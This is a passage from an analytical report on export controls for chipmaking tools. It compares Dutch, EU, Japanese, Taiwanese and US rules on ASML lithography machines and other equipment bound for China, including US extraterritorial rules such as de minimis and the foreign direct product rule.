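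Dassen's forecast suggests that, within a few months, Dutch licensing of these machines for China had moved close to the unpublished presumption of denial that Allen and Benson had thought possible. But this is only a company's forecast, and the government still says it judges every application separately.

### How the Dutch took over licensing of the older machines

Dutch law did not yet cover the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, but under US rules published in October 2023, ASML needed an American licence to ship them to a limited number of advanced Chinese fabs. Dassen expected "a handful of fabs" to be refused. American officials were deciding on exports from the Netherlands that the Dutch government did not restrict. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* reports that members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, and that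 ASML struggled with two separate licensing systems.

The Dutch government ended this arrangement by tightening its own rule. An amendment of 2 September 2024, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), extended the rule to immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. It took effect on 7 September, a day after publication. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML said it would now apply to the Dutch government instead of the American one for export licences for both models. It cited a provision of the US export regulations under which the Dutch requirement takes precedence over the American one.

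The Dutch government regained the decision over its own exports. Washington gave up its decision on a few fabs but gained a licence check on every Chinese buyer of these machines. How much the change restricted sales depends on how many applications the Dutch have refused, and they don't publish refusals by customer. ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances, so it probably didn't expect many refusals.

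### Inspection tools, upgrades and the EU list

From 1 April 2025 the Dutch list also covered measuring and inspection tools. According to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), these include certain systems that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on a patterned wafer, and certain systems that measure alignment to within 0.5 nm. The amendment also added more deposition tools, some cleaning tools and software for designing the masks that DUV machines use.

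It also added equipment that raises the output of a listed immersion machine by at least 1%. Without this control, a fab that can't buy another machine could upgrade its existing ones to produce more wafers. For a fab with twenty machines, a 10% upgrade would add as much output as two extra machines.

In November 2025, part of the Dutch control list moved to the common EU list. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records that the immersion machines with the best overlay, 1.50 nm or less, had been on that list since 15 November. The older immersion machines, the inspection tools and the upgrades stayed on the national list. Dutch customs itself converted the affected licences, which kept their original expiry dates.

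| ASML machines | Licence requirement | Who decides on a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | On the Wassenaar and EU lists before 2019 | Dutch government |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models, including the 2050i and 2100i | Dutch list from 1 September 2023, EU list from 15 November 2025 | Dutch government |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | US rule of October 2023 for some advanced fabs, Dutch list from 7 September 2024 | US government for those fabs at first, Dutch government since 7 September 2024 |
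| Some measuring and inspection tools | Dutch list from 1 April 2025 | Dutch government |
| Upgrades that raise the output of listed immersion machines | Dutch list from 1 April 2025 | Dutch government |

The United States has also questioned how well the Dutch enforce these rules. In June 2026 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick accused ASML of getting around the restrictions and said that one of its most advanced machines had reached China. ASML denied this, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in July that the authorities saw no reason for enforcement action at that point. In the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), he would not say whether the Americans had shared any evidence, but he agreed that unproven allegations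 and foreign pressure should not steer Dutch export controls.

### What EU law leaves to member states

Regulation 2021/821, usually called the Dual-Use Regulation, governs EU exports of goods with civilian and military uses. A company in any of the 27 member states needs a licence to send anything on the common list, Annex I of the regulation, out of the EU. The European Commission can update the list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission counted seven such acts in a July 2026 report.

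Article 9 lets a member state ban the export of an item that is not on the common list, or require a licence for it, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch regulation of 2023 is based on this article.

Free movement of goods inside the EU weakens a national control list. If a German dealer buys a deposition tool that only the Dutch list covers and resells it to a fab in Shanghai, the shipment to Germany needs no Dutch licence because it isn't an export. The tool is then exported from Germany, where it may not be on any list.

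Article 10 partly closes the gap. Once the Netherlands has notified its list, German authorities can require a licence for the same tool by telling the dealer that the sale raises a security or human rights concern, but only if they know about the sale. In March 2023 the Government of the Netherlands said that no country had yet used this provision, and it wasn't sure that others would quickly follow its list, since few of them make such tools. The gap matters less for lithography machines, which Dutch staff must install, than for smaller tools, parts and software.

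Adding an item to the EU's common control list closes the gap. ASML's most advanced immersion machines were added in 2025 without agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, on the basis of EU countries' individual commitments to control extra items. All the items on a second Dutch list, the *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (published in the Staatscourant, 2024), also moved to the common list, and the Dutch government repealed that regulation. The September 2026 update also added some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times.

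The licence requirement for the NXT:2000i moved to the EU list in November 2025, so a future Dutch government can't drop it by itself. That government could still approve every application, because national authorities continue to issue the licences.

### Whether Wassenaar limits what the Dutch can control

The 2023 regulation covers only tools missing from the common EU list, and therefore from Wassenaar's, which disproves CSIS's claim that the Dutch cannot control such items. The government has extended the regulation twice. CSIS also says in its paper that EU member states can still develop and enforce their own controls.

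The Dutch government made its view of the law public well before 2023. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Weverling en Wiersma (beiden VVD)* (2020), Sigrid Kaag, then trade minister, told parliament that countries may add national rules to what the export control regimes agree. She said the EU regulation then in force left room for this, and that World Trade Organization members could rely on the organization's exception for essential security interests.

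Ministerial orders are also quick. The September 2024 amendment took effect five days after it was signed. CSIS's claim that the Dutch government prefers to work through Wassenaar when it can is better supported.

EU law allows national export controls only for reasons of public security or human rights. The Dutch could not easily defend a control whose only purpose was to preserve their lead in lithography, although preserving that lead is one of the cabinet's three aims for semiconductor exports. The explanation accompanying the 2023 regulation therefore concentrates on advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction. It adds, more vaguely, that uncontrolled exports could have other long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

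In June 2026, Sjoerdsma described further limits in the Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma (Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking)* (2026). He said it follows from the EU regulation that Dutch controls name no country, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that export control is not an export ban. The last point seems more a matter of policy than of law because, according to the Dutch government's explanation of its 2023 rule, the minister may either require a licence for an unlisted item or prohibit its export.

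### Whether the EU should decide more

In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on export controls. It warned that a patchwork of national lists could divide the single market. It proposed EU-wide controls on items that individual countries had blocked from the international regimes' control lists, a forum for senior national officials, and earlier consultation on new national lists. It did not propose taking licensing away from member states. The 2025 update achieved much of the first proposal without any change to the regulation.

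One argument for giving the EU more authority is that a Dutch decision may hurt the whole bloc. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, notes that China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths, a response to American trade measures, also hit European companies. Reiners expects that Beijing would readily punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from siding with Washington. CSIS also thinks the lack of a central EU licensing body could make retaliation against a single member state more likely. A common decision would spread responsibility across the member states, and might also make it harder for the United States to pressure one mid-sized country.

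The main legal argument against a larger EU role is that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state alone. But the treaties also make trade policy an exclusive EU power, and export controls fall under both. In the *Werner* case of 1995, the EU's Court of Justice held that restricting exports of dual-use goods is part of trade policy even if the purpose is security. It also accepted that member states may restrict such exports for public security reasons where EU law allows it. The treaties therefore leave room for a larger EU role, but governments would have to agree to it.

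There are also practical objections to EU licensing. Officials judge applications partly on secret intelligence, which governments are reluctant to share with 26 others. The Netherlands also has most of the expertise on lithography, and it can change its control list in days. If an EU body needed every member's consent, a single country could block its decisions, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Dutch government also defends its licensing power against Washington. When Sjoerdsma objected to the MATCH Act in June 2026, he called the matter one "for us to decide", NL Times reported.

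A longer common control list is the easier reform, and it solves the problem of goods leaving through another member state. It does little to prevent retaliation, because a Dutch minister still signs the refusal, so China knows which government to punish. Only joint licensing would change that, but licensing is the power that governments have the strongest reasons to keep. As a compromise, member states could agree on a common policy for the most sensitive machines and continue to issue the licences themselves. The Dutch could then present a refusal as European policy, but they would lose some of their freedom to approve sales.

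The Commission is now reviewing the regulation. It had wanted to bring the evaluation forward to early 2025, but announced the launch only in June 2026, in a statement on its latest export control report (European Commission, 2026). A public consultation closed on 15 October. The Commission said changes may be needed to deal with new security threats and reduce the burden on companies, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). It must report its findings to the Parliament and the member states, which would both have to approve any amendment to the regulation itself.

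## How Japan and Taiwan wrote controls into their own law

Japan carried out its side of the 2023 understanding much as the Netherlands did, by adding chipmaking tools to a control list that applies to every destination. Taiwan took no part in the understanding and belongs to none of the international export control regimes. But it has its own licensing law, and since June 2025 it has restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC by name.

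### The 23 types of tool

Japan's controls are based on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. An exporter needs permission from the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry to ship listed goods (Article 48) or transfer listed technology (Article 25). Cabinet orders set out the categories, and an ordinance from the ministry (METI) gives their technical specifications. METI can therefore tighten an existing category without a new act of parliament.

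In 2023 METI added 23 types of tool to the ordinance: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Exporters also need a licence for software that runs the tools and for technology needed to design or make them. METI published the change on 23 May and it took effect on 23 July, according to its *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023).

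CISTEC, a Japanese non-profit that advises companies on export controls, explained the list to exporters in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023). Only one of the four lithography entries is a machine that prints patterns, the immersion DUV type. The others are protective covers for EUV masks, machines that make those covers, and machines that coat and develop photoresist for EUV. The inspection entry also concerns EUV masks. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines from ASML, so the EUV entries matter mainly if China develops its own.

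Japan's list of deposition tools was longer than the American one. CISTEC estimated that one Japanese entry covered at least 95% of the deposition tools that BIS had listed in October 2022, and that the other ten entries covered tools BIS had not listed. The United States could still restrict the tools it had not listed through its end-use control, which Japan did not copy.

The licence an exporter needs depends on the destination. For 42 countries and regions, companies can use a general licence, which covers many shipments. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Exports to about 160 others, including China, need an individual licence. CISTEC welcomed this split in its comment on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その１―全般）* (2023), because it avoided disrupting supplies to friendly chip producers such as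 South Korea and Taiwan.

### Additions from 2024 to 2026

METI has revised the list three times since. The first revision took effect on 8 September 2024 and was meant, METI said, to ensure a "level playing field" with other countries. According to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024), this meant relaxing the entry for immersion lithography. The 2023 version had covered every immersion machine whose finest detail was 45 nm or less by the standard formula. The new version covered these machines only if their overlay was also 2.4 nm or less.

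The Dutch government reached the same threshold from the opposite direction one day earlier, when it raised its overlay limit from 1.5 nm. METI had published its version in July, two months before the Dutch amendment, so the two governments probably coordinated to some extent.

In the same revision, METI added certain scanning electron microscopes, quantum computers and the technology for gate-all-around transistors. The American rule of 6 September 2024 also covered these items, and it made it easier to export to countries with equivalent controls.

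The second revision took effect on 28 May 2025 and was much larger. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) lists new entries for etching, deposition, cleaning, heat treatment and inspection. Several match the Dutch additions of the previous month almost exactly:

- inspection machines that can find defects of 21 nm or smaller on a patterned wafer
- machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm
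- equipment for upgrading immersion lithography machines, with a test that includes raising output by at least 1%

METI also listed imprint lithography machines with an overlay of 4 nm or less. These press a pattern into the resist like a stamp, and Canon sells them as an alternative to EUV for some kinds of chip.

Advanced AI chips joined the list at the same time. METI measures a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and adding up the results for all the processors on the chip. In METI's example, a chip has two 16-bit processors that each manage 200 trillion operations per second:

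2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

The threshold was 6,000, so this chip would need a licence if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. METI dropped the data-exchange condition in the third revision, which took effect on 14 February 2026. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025) describes this as a change of wording, but the shorter text also covers powerful chips with slower connections. METI added no new chipmaking tools to the controls in that revision.

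### Why Japan names no target

When Yasutoshi Nishimura, then the minister, announced the restrictions on the 23 types of tool in March 2023, he said Japan did not have "any particular country in mind". He called the measure a control, not an export ban, and said METI would allow exports as usual if it saw no risk of military use. A Japanese official said "China is not the only risk out there", according to TechHQ's *Japan announces restrictions on chip gear exports* (2023).

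Japanese law allows METI to single out a country. At the same press conference, Nishimura announced a ban on certain industrial exports to Russia, according to METI's transcript. Japan therefore made a political choice not to name China. The neutral wording suits the Wassenaar Arrangement, into which Japan hoped to bring the new controls, and gives Beijing slightly less reason to retaliate.

This neutrality matters for mature-node tools, which fabs use to make older kinds of chip, because METI decides whether a tool needs a licence by looking at the tool, not at the fab that will use it. A listed cleaning machine needs a licence even if it is going to a Chinese fab that makes chips for cars, while an unlisted etching machine usually needs none, even if it is going to a fab that makes 7 nm processors. The second case worries Washington because advanced fabs need many ordinary machines as well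 as the most sophisticated ones.

Precise specifications also mean that similar machines can fall on different sides of a threshold. One entry covers dry-etching machines whose wafer holder has separately adjustable temperature zones, which help the fab etch the whole wafer evenly. The entry required at least 20 zones until May 2025, when METI lowered the minimum to ten. A machine with 12 zones that met the other conditions then became controlled, but one with nine zones remained outside the entry, so a toolmaker could in principle design a version for China that needs no licence.

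CISTEC preferred this approach to the American end-use control. It argued that a list tells companies clearly what they must do and costs them less to follow, and it thought METI had mostly kept to chokepoint tools. This helps Japanese exporters, because a company that sells etching machines may find it hard to know what a customer in Shanghai makes on each line. But METI has to predict which machines will matter, and the three revisions suggest that this is difficult.

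### Checks on buyers and weapons uses

Japan can control goods that are not on the list through its "catch-all" rules, under which an exporter may need a licence for an ordinary item if it could help to develop weapons. METI tightened the rules on conventional weapons on 9 October 2025. Exporters of certain unlisted goods, including machine tools and integrated circuits, must now apply for a licence if they find a significant risk that a buyer will use the goods to develop such weapons, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

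For most destinations, exporters of the specified goods have to check the intended use and the end user themselves. For the most trusted countries, they need a licence only if METI tells them so, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). This provision lets METI stop a suspicious shipment routed through one of these countries to another destination.

METI also publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that it cannot clear of suspicion. The list used to cover weapons of mass destruction and missiles, and METI extended it to conventional weapons from the same date (METI, 2025). METI added 87 organisations, bringing the total to 835 in 15 countries and regions (MLex, *Japan adds 87 entities to export control list over WMD, arms concerns*, 2025). It had already added 42 organisations in January 2025, including some in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan (Global Trade Alert,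 *Japan*, 2025).

The End User List looks like the American Entity List but restricts much less. It names buyers of concern, and exporters need a licence when there is a risk that the buyer will use the goods for weapons. A Chinese fab that makes AI chips for commercial data centres might strengthen China's armed forces in the long run, but an exporter could reasonably conclude that the fab is not developing weapons.

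### The Economic Security Promotion Act

Japan passed a separate Economic Security Promotion Act in 2022. It supports the supply of critical goods and the development of important technologies, and it lets the government screen equipment for essential infrastructure and keep some sensitive patent applications secret. The act does not cover export licensing for chipmaking tools.

The act's supply chain provisions matter most to the chip industry. In December 2022, the government designated semiconductors under the act, along with the tools, materials and parts needed to make them. A company can submit a plan to METI for securing supplies and, if METI approves it, receive subsidies or cheap loans, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. In April 2026, METI approved a Sony subsidiary's plan to produce image sensors, according to the ministry's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)*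 (2026).

METI connects the two laws because it licenses exports and helps decide which producers get public money. In February 2023, while Japan was still considering its tool controls, Nishimura pointed to 1.3 trillion yen of support for semiconductors in the previous year's supplementary budget, according to METI. Such subsidies may also help Japanese toolmakers replace some lost Chinese orders, since new fabs in Japan need tools.

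METI has also begun to use the older trade law to protect industries in which Japan has an economic lead. Since 30 December 2024, companies have had to report certain transfers of technology before they sign a contract, for example when they invest in a foreign company or hire one to manufacture for them. This gives METI time to discuss the risks with the company before the technology leaves Japan. The first 15 technologies included ways of making ceramic capacitors and raw material for carbon fibre (CISTEC, 2025). METI added batteries and other items in June 2025, and scheduled displays and endoscopes for January 2026. Japan officially justifies its tool controls mainly by the risk that the tools will help make weapons. Endoscopes have little connection to weapons, so export control is becoming harder to distinguish from industrial policy.

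### The three countries' rules compared

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Tools on the Commerce Control List | Tools on the Dutch and EU lists | 23 types of tool from July 2023, with many more from May 2025 |
| Named buyers | Entity List, which includes SMIC and other chipmakers | No comparable list for chips; officials consider the buyer of a listed tool | End User List, tied to weapons |
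| End-use tests | Any item under US jurisdiction that the exporter knows will help advanced Chinese fabs | EU rules on weapons and some military uses | Catch-all rules on weapons |
| Nationals who help Chinese fabs | US persons need a licence to support advanced fabs, even with foreign tools | No comparable general rule; licences for exports of listed technology | No comparable general rule; licences for transfers of listed technology |
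| Licensing policy for China | Presumption of denial for advanced fabs with Chinese owners | Case by case | Individual licences; approval if METI finds no risk of military use |

The lists of controlled tools have become fairly similar, but the rules on engineers' work and on ordinary machines differ more. An American engineer may need a licence to help an advanced Chinese fab with a Japanese machine, while a Japanese engineer needs one only if the work involves controlled technology. The United States also restricts ordinary machines for advanced fabs, which Japan mostly does not. TrendForce noted in July 2026 that Chinese companies can take advantage of such differences by buying from suppliers under looser rules, or by installing equipment at mature-node fabs, which no government's export controls directly cover.

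Washington also complains that Japan, like the Netherlands, still lets its firms repair restricted machines in Chinese fabs. Fortune (2024) reported that the Biden administration opened a second set of talks with both allies in 2024 about further controls on tools and memory chips.

On 15 October 2024, five weeks after the first revision of Japan's control list, the leading Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Japan's ambassador. According to The Japan Times (2024), they warned that the United States might impose its own restrictions on Japanese companies, or deny American chip subsidies to toolmakers that sell to China. They also rejected the argument that controls had seriously hurt firms such as Tokyo Electron.

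METI published the large second revision five months later. American pressure may have contributed, though METI said Japan was acting as a responsible owner of technology, in coordination with other countries. Nishimura had taken a more independent position in 2023, when he said that countries may reach different judgments about what to control.

The same principle would count against the MATCH Act. As introduced in April 2026, the bill would ban sales of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by name and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. A later House version gives Japan 240 days, according to Hamamoto (2026), who heads TIMEWELL, a Japanese company that sells export compliance services. The bill was still pending in October, when TIMEWELL (2026)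 advised exporters to review their products and service contracts whether or not it passed.

METI could fairly easily meet the demand to list more tools, because it has listed tools by ordinance three times. A ban on named Chinese chipmakers would be harder to reconcile with its policy of naming no target and approving exports that pose no military risk. It could refuse every application from those companies without announcing a ban, but that would not cover unlisted tools or repairs that need no licence. Some in Japanese industry already expect more pressure. In March 2026 Satoshi Fukuda, who chairs a CISTEC committee of exporters, wrote that Japan must take full account of American concern about chip technology leaking to China through Asia (CISTEC, 2026).

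### Taiwan's controls from outside the regimes

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities". The government bases its list of these goods largely on the EU's lists of dual-use and military goods, so Taiwan has to copy rules it cannot help write. When the EU added ASML's best immersion machines to its common list in November 2025, it also changed the model for Taiwan's list. Japan treats Taiwan as a reliable partner under this arrangement, so exporters can use general licences there.

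Taiwan also keeps its own list of foreign organisations that need special scrutiny. In June 2025 its International Trade Administration added 601 entries, including Huawei and SMIC. Taiwanese companies now need government approval to export to either firm.

Taiwan has come closer to the American system in this respect than Japan or the Netherlands, but it acted late. By the end of 2020, BIS had listed both firms, and American rules on foreign-made chips had forced TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, to stop supplying Huawei. The new listing therefore probably matters less for TSMC's chips than for materials, parts and engineering from smaller Taiwanese firms that American law may not reach.

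American pressure is a plausible reason for the timing of Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC. In October 2024 TSMC alerted US officials that a chip it had made for another customer had turned up in a Huawei AI processor, and BIS began to investigate. Fukuda wrote in 2026 that Washington had been expressing strong concern to Asian governments about leaks to China, and he singled out Taiwan and Malaysia. But Taiwan has its own reason to keep chip technology from China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force, and that could also explain the listing.

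Taiwan's limits on moving production abroad are better evidence of an independent policy. The government has long restricted investment by its chipmakers in mainland China, and for years it kept their fabs there less advanced than their best ones in Taiwan. In April 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to review major investments in other countries. Officials said the aim was to keep TSMC's foreign fabs at least one generation behind its most advanced process in Taiwan, and later spoke of a two-generation gap.

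These limits also apply to TSMC's fabs in Arizona, although the United States wants more advanced production at home. In December 2025 Taiwan's prosecutors charged the local subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a company from friendly Japan, in a case over stolen TSMC trade secrets. They brought the charges partly under a national security law that protects the island's core technologies. Washington had no obvious reason to ask for either measure. Taiwan seems to have followed American policy most closely in choosing which Chinese buyers to restrict, while its rules on where TSMC can make its best chips serve its own security and sometimes conflict with what the United States wants.

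## US jurisdiction over tools made abroad

The Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese controls all depend on governments being willing to restrict their own firms. The United States also claims the right to require licenses for some tools made abroad. This is extraterritorial jurisdiction, in which a country applies its own law to goods or conduct outside its territory, such as a machine that a Dutch firm builds at home and sells to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) announced "extraterritorial controls" on supplies to advanced Chinese fabs.

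BIS can claim jurisdiction over a foreign sale if the machine contains US parts, if US technology helped to make it, or if an American takes part in the work. BIS's *Part 734*, the section of the Export Administration Regulations on jurisdiction, sets out the tests for goods. A machine that meets one of them is "subject to" the regulations, but its seller needs a licence only if separate rules on the type of machine, the destination and the buyer require one. BIS has used this distinction to claim jurisdiction over Dutch and Japanese machines and then waive the licence.

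### US parts: the de minimis rule

The de minimis rule covers a foreign machine when its share of controlled US content is above a threshold. The seller works this out in four steps:

1. Identify the American parts in the machine and the American software sold with it.
2. Keep only the "controlled" ones. As BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* explain, these are broadly the items that would need a US licence if someone shipped them to the same destination on their own.
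3. Divide their fair market value by the value of the whole machine.
4. Compare the result with the threshold for the destination.

The threshold for controlled US content is 25% for most countries, including China, and 10% for a few embargoed ones, such as Iran and North Korea. For some goods BIS has abolished the threshold, so any controlled US content brings them under US jurisdiction.

Because the second step depends on the American control list, BIS can raise a machine's controlled share by adding parts to that list. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking subsystems, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*.

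### US technology: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule ignores the share of US content. There are several versions, each for particular goods and particular buyers or destinations. Under the versions for chipmaking tools, a machine comes under US jurisdiction if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to a covered buyer or destination, and any one of these is true:

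- The machine is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- The plant that made the machine used essential equipment that is itself a product of such technology.
- The machine contains a component, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024) introduced the third test, which reaches much further than the other two. BIS found American tools so common in the world's fabs that it presumes every chip was made with at least one. Modern chipmaking tools always contain chips, so nearly every tool of a listed type meets the test. The presumption is a "red flag", which a seller can in principle overcome by showing where the tool's chips came from.

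### The conduct of US persons

The third route applies to people and companies instead of goods. In October 2022 BIS began requiring Americans to obtain a licence before knowingly supporting advanced Chinese fabs, which greatly affects servicing by American toolmakers. In 2023 BIS exempted American employees of firms based in allied countries, so the two rules on goods pose a greater risk to ASML and Tokyo Electron.

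### An invented €50 million machine

Suppose an allied firm builds a machine worth €50 million with €14 million of American parts. Of those parts, €4 million worth could go to China without a licence, so they don't count. The controlled content is the remaining €10 million, or 20% of the machine's value.

| Threshold | Limit for this machine | Where it applies | Under US jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
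| 25% | €12.5 million | Most countries, including China | No |
| 10% | €5 million | Iran, North Korea and a few others | Yes |
| 0% | None | Certain chipmaking tools bound for China | Yes |

The firm can therefore sell the machine to China without a US licence, unless BIS has set a zero threshold for that type of tool. If BIS started to require a licence for the other €4 million of parts, the controlled share of the same machine would rise to 28%, and the sale would no longer be exempt under the 25% threshold.

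Suppose the firm replaces every American part, but the machine still has a €50 controller chip from a Taiwanese fab that uses American etching machines. The chip is one millionth of the machine's value, but under the product rule it gives BIS jurisdiction if the rule covers that type of tool and buyer. Whether the firm then needs a licence depends largely on the country it ships from.

### From Huawei to ASML

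BIS first used the foreign direct product rule on a large scale against Huawei, which it had put on the Entity List in 2019. In May 2020 it claimed jurisdiction over chips that Huawei designed and foreign fabs made with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies designed, so in August BIS extended the rule to nearly any foreign chip made with US technology if Huawei was involved in the sale. TSMC could not run its fabs without American tools, so the rule forced it to drop Huawei, then one of its largest customers.

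In 2019, the 25% US-content threshold kept ASML's EUV machine outside US jurisdiction. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, issued in October 2023, set a zero threshold for some immersion DUV machines bound for fabs that make advanced logic chips. It made an exception for any country that had put the same machines on its own control list. Japan had already done so, and the Netherlands qualified for the exception in September 2024, when it listed the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

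BIS was slow to update its regulation. A footnote named only Japan until January 2025, when BIS added the Netherlands in response to questions from industry.

### The rules of 2 December 2024

BIS then created two foreign direct product rules because, it said, Chinese fabs of concern were still buying foreign tools that depended on US technology. It gave firms until 31 December 2024 to comply.

The countrywide rule covers listed advanced tools sent anywhere in China or to other places under a US arms embargo. The other rule covers a much wider range of tools but applies only to certain buyers. It began with 16 organisations that BIS marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. Nine were among 140 that BIS added to the list the same day, and seven were already on it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing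 Items* (2024). In January 2025 BIS extended this rule to any Chinese site that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, even if BIS has never named its owner.

BIS also set a zero threshold for US content in tools of the same types that contain a controlled American chip. Without this rule, a tool with an American-made chip could have fallen outside US jurisdiction even though one with a Taiwanese chip was covered.

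### Who was exempt

Exporters in 33 countries don't need an American licence under either rule, unless they belong to a company from China or another embargoed country. The list in BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* includes Japan, the Netherlands, most of the rest of Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore.

| Exporter | Advanced tools, to anywhere in China | Wider range of tools, to the covered fabs |
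|---|---|---|
| Dutch or Japanese firm, from home | No licence | No licence |
| South Korean firm, from home | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls | Licence for one class of tools, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Taiwanese firm, from home | Licence, unless Taiwan has equivalent controls | Licence for the full range |
| Japanese firm, from Malaysia | Licence | Licence for one class of tools |
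| American firm, from Malaysia | Licence | Licence for the full range |

Unlike Taiwan, South Korea belongs to a group of trusted countries that the regulations call A:5, so BIS gave it better terms. The only class of tools in the table includes immersion machines like the NXT:1980i.

The restriction in the last row may have had the most practical effect, because American toolmakers were supplying many of their Chinese customers from Southeast Asia. The new rules restricted those shipments but not Dutch and Japanese toolmakers' exports from their home countries, so the rules probably constrained American firms more than their main foreign competitors.

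BIS softened the effect through its licensing policy, which in practice allows for backfill by foreign suppliers. For the covered fabs, it normally reviews an application case by case if a foreign tool that needs no American licence can do the same job. For example, if Tokyo Electron can legally sell a Chinese fab an equivalent machine, Lam or a South Korean firm can argue for a licence.

BIS said it exempted the 33 governments because they belong to multilateral export control regimes and have the power to control important tools. South Korea also belongs to Wassenaar, so membership can't explain why BIS left it out. Matching American controls was probably not the test either, since only eleven countries had by then earned the separate licence exception for doing so. It is more likely that the Netherlands and Japan were exempted because they had joined the 2023 understanding, and most of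 the others because they had few tools to sell, while South Korea had made no similar commitment and had toolmakers that could profit.

The exemption gave Washington bargaining power because BIS can withdraw it. Under the countrywide product rule, a Dutch machine bound for China remains subject to US regulations even though ASML doesn't need a US licence. BIS could require one by removing the Netherlands from a list, and US law allows it to do so without consulting the public. The same rule gave South Korea a reason to adopt controls, since its firms could then ship advanced tools without US permission.

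The exemption was a generous reward, though, because the Dutch and Japanese governments received it without agreeing to stop servicing or to copy the American end-use controls, and they would lose it only if BIS was willing to start a public dispute. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026) would make American controls automatic for any supplier country that missed the MATCH Act's deadline.

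### Firms that listed organisations own

Entity List restrictions traditionally applied only to the organisations BIS named, so an unlisted subsidiary could often keep buying. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule, often called the affiliates rule, that extended the restrictions to any foreign firm at least 50% owned by listed organisations.

The rule adds together the shares held by listed companies. If one listed company owns 30% of a fab and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the fab is covered. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a fab, the fab is covered, although the listed company's indirect stake is only 30%.

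This would have addressed part of the House Select Committee's complaint that American toolmakers had moved sales to new companies standing in for restricted ones. It would not have covered a new fab owned 40% by SMIC and 60% by a city government.

The ownership test also applied to the product rules. It would have made little difference to Dutch and Japanese sales under the December 2024 rules because of the exemptions. But the Huawei rule has no list of exempt countries, so a Japanese machine for an unlisted fab half-owned by Huawei could have needed an American licence.

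BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented as a continuation of the truce. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, and its commerce ministry linked the decision to the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

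The affiliates rule was therefore not in force in early December 2026. An exporter could easily get this wrong, because the ownership test still appears in the August 2026 version of Part 734 as if it applied.

### The legal dispute

Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its nationals do abroad. The US persons rule raises the fewest objections because it rests mostly on nationality. A Dutch company that ships a machine from the Netherlands to China is neither a US national nor acting on US territory.

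The main American argument is that the United States could refuse to export its technology at all, so it may also set conditions on exporting it, including conditions on what foreigners make with it. BIS argues that if a tool needs a licence to leave the United States, an equivalent foreign tool that depends on US technology should need one too.

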